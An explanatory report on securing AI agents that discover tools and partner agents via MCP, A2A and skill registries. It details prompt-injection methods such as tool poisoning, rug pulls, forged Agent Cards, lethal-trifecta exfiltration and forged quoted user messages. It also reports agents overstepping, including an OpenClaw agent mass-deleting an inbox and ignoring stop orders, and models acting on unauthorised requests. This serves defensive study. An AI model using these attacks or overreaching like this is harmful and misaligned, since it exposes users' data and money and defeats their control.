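# Can general AI agents that discover new tools and other agents be run securely?

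## How agents find tools and partners, and where an attacker can reach them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task for a person by using tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a payment service or another program. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition but gives a similar working description. Many agents have a fixed set of tools. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might only look up orders and issue refunds, because its developer gave it those two tools and no way to get others. Such a fixed-tool agent is comparatively easy to check, since someone can read the code of both tools before customers use the agent.

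An open-ended agent may add tools, or hand work to other agents, that nobody chose before the task began. Researchers and developers disagree on whether anyone can make such an agent secure. Some think it is impossible with today's language models. Others expect better-trained models to be safe enough. Still others rely on limits enforced by software outside the model, or on identity checks, vetting and accountability between parties that don't know each other.

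Suppose a user asks her agent to arrange a trip to a conference for under $1,500. The agent has access to her calendar, mailbox and payment card. It has no tool for comparing air fares, so it finds one in a public registry, and it arranges the room with the hotel's booking agent. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) lists flight and hotel booking, with payment tokens in the messages, among the real uses of A2A, a standard for communication between agents.

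### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model a context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. The context contains the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the work so far. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call with its arguments. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and returns the context to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. For the trip, the first pass might open the conference invitation to get the dates, the second might check them against the calendar, and the tenth might pay for a flight.

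Everything the agent learns goes into one context, including the user's budget, the fare tool's description, an airline's small print and the hotel agent's reply. Some developers train their models to rank the user's instructions above a stranger's, but training does not guarantee that a model will always do so. However, the model can act only by writing a request, which the harness can refuse to run.

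### How a new tool arrives

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in 2024, is widely used to connect tools to agents. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of its current version by Model Context Protocol (2026). The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes how a client on the agent's side communicates with a server run by the tool's provider. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool with its name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of its inputs. The standard's own example is a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a city or zip code. The harness puts this entry into the model's context. If the model then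 asks for the weather in New York, the client sends `tools/call` with that argument, and the server returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy), which the client passes to the model.

When the server runs on the provider's own machine, the agent's side never sees the code. It sees only the description before the call and the result after it, both supplied by the provider. Providers can also attach short labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. According to a March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The standard therefore requires clients to distrust the labels unless they trust the server, but according to the post, most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse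 a tool call. People who build autonomous agents tend to regard such confirmations as friction, according to the same post.

The list of tools can change in the middle of a task. A server whose tools have changed should notify any client that has subscribed to such notices, which then requests the list again. Other clients find out when they next fetch the list; in the standard's example, a stored copy counts as fresh for five minutes. Providers can have good reasons for changing a list. One contributor to *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in, then register that user's own tools. According to the change log from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision stopped servers from varying their lists between connections. A list may still depend on the caller's credentials, however, so a provider could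 show an inspector one set of tools and a customer another without breaking the rule. The security advice to clients on the Model Context Protocol site covers confirmation prompts, checks on results, timeouts and logs, but not comparing a rewritten description with the one the user first approved.

An agent with many tools cannot practically keep every tool's definition in its context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions for a typical setup of five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens (fragments of words) before the model does any work, and warns that models choose tools less well once they have more than 30 to 50. With tool search, the model instead starts with little more than a search function. It sends a query such as "weather", and up to five matching definitions, by default, are then added to its context. Anthropic turns this on by default in its kit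 for building agents.

This kind of search does not by itself make an agent open-ended, because the developer has to supply the catalogue, which can hold up to 10,000 tools. The distinction is less clear when the catalogue includes a remote MCP server, because the developer picks the server but the provider decides which tools are on it. Anthropic's sample code approves every tool on one remote server in advance with a single wildcard. The search also works on text that providers write. Anthropic advises putting likely keywords into tool names and descriptions so that a tool turns up for more requests, and a dishonest provider can use the same method.

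Agents also acquire skills, which are bundles of files that direct an agent through a job. A skill contains at least one file of written instructions. Is It Agent Ready's *Implement A2A Agent Card*, a harmless example, is a short page in plain English that explains which file to publish on a website, which fields to include, and where to send the site's address for a check. Unlike a tool description, which should only inform the model, a skill is meant to instruct it. A filter that looked for commands in text from strangers would therefore flag every skill.

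### OpenClaw

The best-known agent that grows by adding skills is OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. It manages the inbox and calendar, runs programs, browses the web, works through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and acts without waiting for a prompt. By April 2026, about 359,000 people had starred its code on GitHub. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September, changed how OpenClaw handles skills, plugins, memory and security. October's release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added a way to discover installed skills.

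New skills come from a public library called ClawHub. According to Clawdbytes (2026), one command installs a skill and adds its instruction file to the agent's system context, where an operator's own standing instructions normally go. The library held 5,705 skills on February 7, 2026. *awesome openclaw skills*, a hand-picked list, left out 396 of them because security researchers had identified them as malicious, and its compilers warn that developers can change or replace the remaining skills at any time.

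### How an agent finds a partner

MCP treats whatever is at the other end as a tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is for connecting to agents that have their own tasks to perform. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent that takes on work publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, skills, address and login requirements. *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to obtain a card. The client can fetch it from a standard location on the provider's web domain, query a registry, or use details that a developer configured in advance. An open-ended agent relies on the first two.

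For the trip, the user's agent fetches the card from the hotel's domain, the model finds room booking in the list of skills, and the harness sends a message asking for three nights. The hotel's agent opens a task with its own ID and reports the task's state as it goes (submitted, working, completed or failed). It can also pause to ask for more information, a credential or an approval. When the task is done, it sends back a booking confirmation. A2A assumes that the partner is opaque, so the user's agent learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plan. Unlike an MCP tool, which declares its inputs in a structured format, a partner agent can ask for anything in free text partway through the task.

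Attackers can also get in through the card. Its text goes into the model's context and determines where the work goes, and the second part of Ghumare's guide advises developers to treat it as untrusted input. *a2a samples*, the protocol's sample code, gives the same warning, with the example of a malicious agent whose description contains text crafted to steer the model. A signature can show that nobody has tampered with a card, but not that its publisher is honest. Discovery among strangers is also still at an early stage. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards to list in a public catalogue and found that most did not follow the standard.

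### Registries

A registry is a searchable list of tools or agents, and registries vary widely in how they check their entries. The official MCP Registry lists servers but doesn't host their software. Providers submit a server's name, where to find it and how to start it, which the launch post from Model Context Protocol (2025) calls self-reported information. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. A listing doesn't establish what the server does, because the maintainers leave code scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries.

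Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and illegal content when they find it, but they leave up servers with known security holes. Removal also takes time to reach users, because the entry stays readable with the status "deleted" and every marketplace that copied it must notice the change and act on it. The maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch updates about once an hour.

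A2A does not prescribe a standard interface for registries. One community project, the A2A Registry, accepts any live agent with a valid card, on the stated principle "We trust the agent card."

### What security means here, and how it fails

An agent of this kind is secure if it sends its user's private data only where the task requires, takes no action beyond what she authorised, and can do only limited damage when something fails. Some data has to leave her machine, since the hotel needs her name and dates. A purchase can be within her $1,500 budget and still be unauthorised, such as a $900 watch she didn't ask for. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions and environment. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attack that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions in a sealed-off environment could expose a great deal if the agent had broad access to files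 and stored passwords.

The central attack is prompt injection, in which untrusted content makes a language model do something its user did not ask for. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, including tool descriptions and messages from other agents. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

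An agent that falls for this is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the output file, and the compiler overwrote records that the user had no right to change. Krebs reports a similar case from January 2026, in which an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and an AI agent that sorted these reports read it. The attacker also exploited several other flaws and got a rogue copy of OpenClaw onto thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

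Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. A rug pull means making a tool harmful after someone has approved it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, matches attacks on MCP tools with similar attacks in A2A, such as Agent Cards that imitate a legitimate agent's name and skills.

Attacks from outside therefore come from people who write the content an agent reads, from tool providers or from partner agents. An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by overreaching. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found her OpenClaw agent deleting the messages in her inbox en masse, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she ordered it to from her phone, and she had to run to the computer.

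The conference trip has at least seven points of entry:

1. Anyone who knows the user's address can send her an email or a calendar invitation, and the agent reads both while it looks for the conference dates.
2. In the registry, a provider with no fares to compare can list a plausible tool, fill its description with the right keywords and wait for a model to pick it.
3. The fare tool's description enters the context before the agent has made a single call to the tool. A poisoned one might tell the model to search the mailbox for loyalty numbers first. The input form offers a quieter route, since a required field for "travel notes" invites the model to fill in whatever it knows about her.
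4. Fare results carry text from airlines, resellers and reviewers. An honest tool passes it on all the same.
5. The provider can alter the tool between the search on Monday and the purchase on Tuesday.
6. A false Agent Card can copy the hotel's in every detail except the address to which the agent sends the work.
7. The hotel's agent can ask for a passport scan or a further deposit in the middle of the booking. The hotel may be honest and know nothing of it, if an earlier guest's message has hijacked its agent.

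The agent can also overreach without any of these. It might buy a non-refundable ticket for $1,480, leaving only $20 for the room, or cancel a meeting to make the dates fit.

The danger also depends on what else the agent has open. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol post concludes that risk belongs to the whole session rather than to any single server. A fare tool that is harmless on its own can be used for theft once the user's mailbox is also open. Removing any one of the three elements would make the user a good deal safer, but her agent needs her dates and card to book anything, has to read what strangers have written to compare fares, and has to send messages to pay.

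## The case that such agents cannot be secured with today's language models

In June 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and other organisations published *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of designs for agents that resist prompt injection. None of the designs is for an agent that can take on any task. The researchers think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences both rely on the current class of language models. They use "general-purpose agent" to mean one that has powerful tools, such as the ability to run code, and that people expect to solve arbitrary tasks while it reads data from third parties. An open-ended agent also gets some of its tools from third parties.

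Developers can train a model to reject suspicious text, warn it in its prompt, or have a second model scan for attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call these defences heuristic because they make an attack harder without ruling it out, and they expect better versions to have the same weakness. They compare the problem with adversarial examples in computer vision, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have worked on that problem for more than a decade without solving it. Asking the user to confirm each risky step works in theory, but a tired user will approve unsafe steps as well as safe ones.

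They propose a strict rule instead. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. For the conference trip, the rule applies as soon as the registry returns its search results, before the agent has looked up any fares, because a stranger wrote the fare tool's description. The recommended designs satisfy the rule by restricting the agent, for example by fixing its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, which means the list cannot include tools the agent has not yet found.

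The thesis applies only to current models and concerns guarantees, which are a higher standard than a low failure rate. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", takes a stricter position. In a review also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) advises designers to assume that anyone who gets text into the context controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. This is an assumption for planning, and in practice models ignore many of the instructions that attackers plant.

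### One channel for instructions and data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the user's request and any text from strangers reach it as one sequence of tokens.

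*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that the obvious repairs fail. If a developer puts markers around untrusted text, an attacker can write the same markers. If the model gives some sources priority, the attacker can claim to be one of them. A second model added to check the first can also be fooled. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the security project OWASP, likewise told a London security conference that no reliable mechanism separates the privileges of system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

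Schneier and Raghavan write, "Models can't verify tool semantics, only syntax." This limit matters especially for discovery. A model can see that the fare tool takes an origin, a destination and a date, but not what the provider's code does with them. In the essay's example, a tool labelled "Submit SQL query" might copy out the whole database.

In a second essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan compare a model to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. A customer who orders a cheeseburger and then says "ignore previous instructions and give me the contents of the cash drawer" will not get the cash. The worker knows what the job involves, notices when something is off, and can ask the manager. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models are worse at all of this, and that giving them tools and independence makes the consequences worse.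 They suspect that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. A restaurant could have a fast and secure agent by training it narrowly on food orders and having it refer everything else to a person. An open-ended agent is meant to be smart, so on this view it must either check everything slowly or be insecure.

The essays are less certain than their strongest sentences suggest. The second calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but it also says that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune, or how much of the weakness comes from training. The first says only that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". The essays explain why every known repair has failed, but they do not prove that none can work. Similarly, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) says that "We have zero agentic AI systems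 that are secure against these attacks", which describes the field in August 2025 but does not prove that such systems are impossible.

The first essay claims that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. One reader objected that we rely on shops and hospitals even though they depend on fallible people. This is a good objection, and anyone who wants to put controls around the model starts from it. But redundancy works best when the parts fail independently, and the same sentence might fool all five copies of one model.

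Discovery can also go wrong without any injected instruction. Many websites publish a file named llms.txt to guide language models around the site. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, these files pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that only contacted their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, were involved.

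The website owners had made an honest mistake, so even a model that spotted every hostile command would have found none in their files. The test supports the sceptics' view that an agent cannot judge a tool by its description. But it doesn't show that the failure was unavoidable, since ordinary software could refuse a package registered an hour earlier.

### How a new tool completes the lethal trifecta

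Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* how an attacker can steal data once an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. None of the tools has to be faulty. The attacker writes an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent then fetches the private data and uses another tool to send it to the attacker. GitHub's MCP server had all three properties by itself. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that contained that code.

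The third property is the easiest to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, can send out stolen data as part of the address it requests. A link can send out data the same way when the user clicks it.

Discovering new tools tends to complete the combination. Suppose the conference traveller took precautions, so that her agent could read her calendar and her own notes but no text from strangers, and could not send anything out. The agent then adds the fare tool from the registry. The tool's description and results are text from a stranger, and every call sends its arguments to the provider's server. The agent already had the private data, so a single remote tool from an unknown provider supplies both missing properties. A tool that ran on her own machine without a network connection would supply only the untrusted text, but few fare-comparison tools could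 work that way.

Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft flaws of this kind that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison argues that vendors can't do the same for users who mix tools from different sources, because no vendor sees the combination. An open-ended agent finds tools as it works, so the combination doesn't exist until the task is running.

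Even companies that choose every tool their agents use have overlooked ways for data to leak. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes several cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of approved domains, including Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor wrote an injection that contained the attacker's Anthropic key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Salesforce let its agent's interface load images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers bought the domain and received customer data there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but images in those messages could pass data to an attacker when the user opened the messages. These companies knew in advance what their agents could reach, which a user whose agent picks up tools during a task does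 not.

Willison also argues that a filter that catches most attacks is not enough. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but in web security, Willison writes, "95% is very much a failing grade"; elsewhere Willison gives the figure as 99%. Such filters fall short because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through after 69 attempts and a 63% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, which can help the defender or the attacker. A filter may block every version of one idea, but an attacker who finds a version that works can use it on every customer of the same product.

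*The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge builders, who could not trust their iron and so used more than they needed. Willison agreed with most of this but thought it the wrong approach to security, because an adversary will deliberately look for the 1% of cases where the protection fails, and find them.

Avoiding the trifecta is not a complete defence either. According to Poireault, Fogel called it a helpful heuristic but said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. The framework covers data theft, but an agent needs only a hostile instruction and the power to act on it to delete a mailbox or buy a $900 watch.

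Developers object that models have become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on most plans to a mode in which it approves most of its own actions. Anthropic cited an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, and one of its staff said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison hoped that this was true but wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that such a mode might miss. In this attack, a code package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files with a named helper program before running the tests. The request is normal for a programmer, but the helper program, which is a new tool to the agent, steals the data.

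### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a demonstration in July 2026 that resembles Willison's example. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check an open-source library for security holes, a use that vendors advertise. Instructions injected into the library led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack, called "Friendly Fire", worked against ordinary installations of Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and of Codex, in modes where the agents approve their own commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* identifies the model behind Codex as GPT-5.5.

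In the accompanying policy brief, AI Now Institute argues that models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and that developers cannot fix this in the model itself because it comes from the architecture. It therefore advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or access sensitive systems, including remote services. Taken literally, the advice rules out the conference traveller's agent, which reads strangers' text and can access her mailbox and payment card.

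The brief also rejects human approval as a remedy, because people under time pressure stop reading the approval prompts. An Anthropic study quoted by Willison supports this. The company slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic concluded that its automatic mode, which would have blocked 89% of those commands, was the better safeguard, but AI Now concluded that organisations should not use agents in such settings at all.

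The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on several leading models with their standard protections. It doesn't measure how often the attack works, and one successful exploit cannot show that every future model will be vulnerable. The claim about architecture therefore depends on the single-channel argument, which Schneier and Raghavan leave partly open. The advice is strongest where one failure would be intolerable, and the brief mainly covers such settings, including national security and critical infrastructure.

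### When true and false claims look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a more precise argument. It begins with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved the request. The agent should act on the email only if the approval is real. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag it, because the email contains no suspicious command. A defence that stops outside text from influencing the agent would also block refunds that the department head did approve.

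The argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on five things: its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist with the patient's consent, but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions, and argue that an attacker succeeds by falsifying one of the five, such as by forging the sender or inventing a permission.

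The proof needs only two situations. Suppose the hotel's agent writes, halfway through the booking, that a new policy requires a further $200 deposit. The policy may be real, or an attacker may have taken over the hotel's agent and invented it. If the traveller's agent sees exactly the same thing in both situations, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It then makes a mistake with probability p when the policy is fake and 1 − p when it is real. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. No training or prompt can change this, because the agent lacks the information it would need to tell the two situations apart.

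Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their result applies only where two such situations exist, and they do not prove that every deployment has them. An agent can tell the two apart by asking the user, checking an outside record, or requiring cryptographic proof of who sent the message. But each method covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new claims. In the hotel example, a phone call to the front desk would help, but proof of the sender's identity wouldn't, because the message really does come from the hotel's agent.

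The theorem also leaves out how often each situation occurs and what a mistake costs. If one such deposit request in a thousand is fake, an agent that always pays loses an average of 20 cents per request, which most travellers would accept for a working booking service. Attackers would send more fake requests once they learned that the agent always paid. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out a design that lets small payments through and requires verification for large ones.

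Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested whether real systems make these mistakes. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the user's email assistant already had permission to reply. In the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at telling the versions apart, where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The low scores were partly expected, because the emails deliberately avoided the vocabulary that such detectors flag and the detectors had no access to what the user had authorised. They still show that scanning incoming text is the wrong method for this kind of attack.

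Training against injection did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. The claim made little difference, since the models replied almost as often to the neutral emails (49.8% and 85.1%). The main problem was that both models did more than the user had asked, even without an attacker. On a separate set of cruder, human-written injections, neither model sent anything.

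In the most striking experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the attacker, writing emails meant to make an assistant running on the same model send a message without authorisation. A judge explained why each attempt had failed, and the attacker revised it, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, unrevised emails. The first email alone worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker usually forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it lower down in the email thread, where the assistant took it for a real instruction from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

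The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% is good evidence that testing with a fixed list of attacks can make an agent look far safer than it is. However, the attacker in the 96.7% result knew the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 attempts at each scenario. Those instructions also told the assistant to send messages without asking the user first, which removed the simplest form of verification. Success meant sending an unauthorised email, which may be much less serious than giving away a password. Software could also counter the most common trick by checking whether the quoted message is in the user's sent mail.

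In one variant, the attacker was supposed to use only persuasion, without forged messages. This attack succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2 but rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the variant as exploratory because the attacker kept breaking the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of task to an agent, and a colleague then asked the agent for something outside it. Three leading models carried out the improper request in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases when they had no history of normal requests. After they saw some normal requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. An agent that has just discovered a partner has no such history with it, and a dishonest partner could behave well for a while to create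 one.

In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted request, such as updating a tracker, with one that the user had not approved, such as confirming a deal with an outside supplier. The agents often treated permission for the first as permission for the second. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside communication needed her approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Since one clear sentence prevented most of the failures, some of them seem to come from vague instructions rather than a permanent flaw in language models. But the user has to know which boundary to state, which is harder when she doesn't know what tools or partners her agent will find.

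### A mathematical limit on input filters

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on one particular defence, a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They checked the proof by computer. It starts from a score f(x) for how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt x, and a threshold τ. Prompts that score below τ are safe. The filter D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), and a developer would like it to have three properties:

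- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves safe prompts exactly as they were.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt scores below τ after the rewrite.

No filter can have all three properties if the space of prompts is connected (in one piece), the harm score is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and only prompts below a threshold of 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe. The general proof uses the same argument to show that there is a prompt on the edge of the safe region that the filter cannot change.

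One prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless, so Bhatt and colleagues also ask when other prompts stay unsafe. A continuous filter can move prompts near that fixed prompt only a short distance, so it can lower their scores only a little. Suppose K limits how far the filter stretches distances, and ℓ limits how fast the score changes along the filter's path. Then the filter can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) for each unit of distance from the fixed prompt. Where harm rises faster than that, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

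Bhatt and colleagues show that each of the main assumptions is necessary by giving a counterexample that lacks it. In the one-dimensional case, a filter that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and turns everything else into 0 is perfectly safe and preserves every safe prompt, but it isn't continuous. A blocklist that replaces forbidden requests with a refusal works the same way. In a test on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, 66 of 82 regions were unsafe without a filter. Simulated filters that didn't have to be continuous left 55 regions unsafe when they could move a prompt by one step, and none when they could move it by eight.

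Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so the assumption of continuity fits them poorly. Bhatt and colleagues correctly respond that one can always draw a continuous surface through the observed scores, but the problematic point on that surface may not correspond to any text a person could type. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete filter that preserves utility must map at least two different prompts to the same one. This is hardly a problem for developers, because a filter can meet that condition by replacing every attack with the same harmless sentence.

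The theorem does not cover better training, new model architectures, filters on the model's output, human review or combinations of defences, according to the paper. It also doesn't apply when a model has no unsafe region at the chosen threshold, as was the case for GPT-5 Mini at a threshold of 0.5. So the theorem rules out one kind of perfect filter but shows little about the security of a whole agent.

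The proof also assumes that a prompt's text determines how harmful the model's response is, which may not be true for agents. In the hotel example, the same text is harmless if the policy is real and harmful if it is fake, so no filter could sort it correctly, even one whose output could change abruptly between similar prompts. This makes Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument the more serious one for an agent that deals with strangers, because a better filter gets around the trilemma, but identical situations remain a problem until someone verifies the claim.

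### Limiting the damage

Both proofs concern whether a defence makes mistakes, and neither sets a minimum on the harm a mistake does. If the traveller gives her agent a card with a total spending limit of $1,500, an attacker who fools the agent every time still cannot spend more than that. The harm from leaked private data is harder to limit, because she cannot take back a passport scan once a stranger has it. But she can keep the scan from the agent until the hotel needs it.

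Most of the people who make the case against current models accept this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design may keep a system secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe injection as the first of seven steps in an attack. Later steps include gaining privileges, spreading to other systems and finally doing the harm, and they argue that defenders can intervene at these later steps. Fogel also wants to constrain what an agent can do after a successful injection, but warns that familiar controls can fail. Poireault reports cases in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it contained the commands the attack needed, and others in which the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

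OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, shows how such a limit reduces what a system can do. It restricts the outgoing web requests that could carry stolen data, using fixed rules that hold even if the model is deceived. Injected text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the mode for removing one part of the trifecta, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because users lose some functions. An open-ended agent would lose more, since it cannot call a newly found remote tool without sending a request to a stranger's server.

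## The case that better-trained models will be safe enough

Lockdown Mode protects users by removing functions, so it poorly suits an agent meant to find new ones. The alternative is to treat resistance to manipulation as a skill that models learn through training and that improves as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has set out this view most fully, although it combines training with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the goal is for users to be able to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

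An open-ended agent needs this skill more than a fixed-tool agent does. A developer who gives an agent two tools can write rules for both, but nobody can write a rule in advance for the "travel notes" field in a fare tool that nobody knew the conference traveller's agent would find. A sensible assistant would write "window seat" there and leave out her passport number without needing a rule.

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved, and aims to make attacks rarer and more expensive. Proofs that some mistakes are unavoidable do not refute the case for better-trained models, because that case does not promise perfect security.

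### Attacks as social engineering

In early prompt injections, an attacker could simply add instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models that visited the page often obeyed. Smarter models fall for this less often, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), and the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the use of false pretexts to manipulate people. In one 2025 attack on ChatGPT, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system and claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research her emails about a new-employee process.

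Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such an email, as they would Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund request. OpenAI points out that companies already employ people whom strangers regularly lie to. A customer-service worker can give refunds, and some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived. Her employer gives her rules, expects that someone will occasionally fool her anyway, and uses software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the agent's position would work under. It expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

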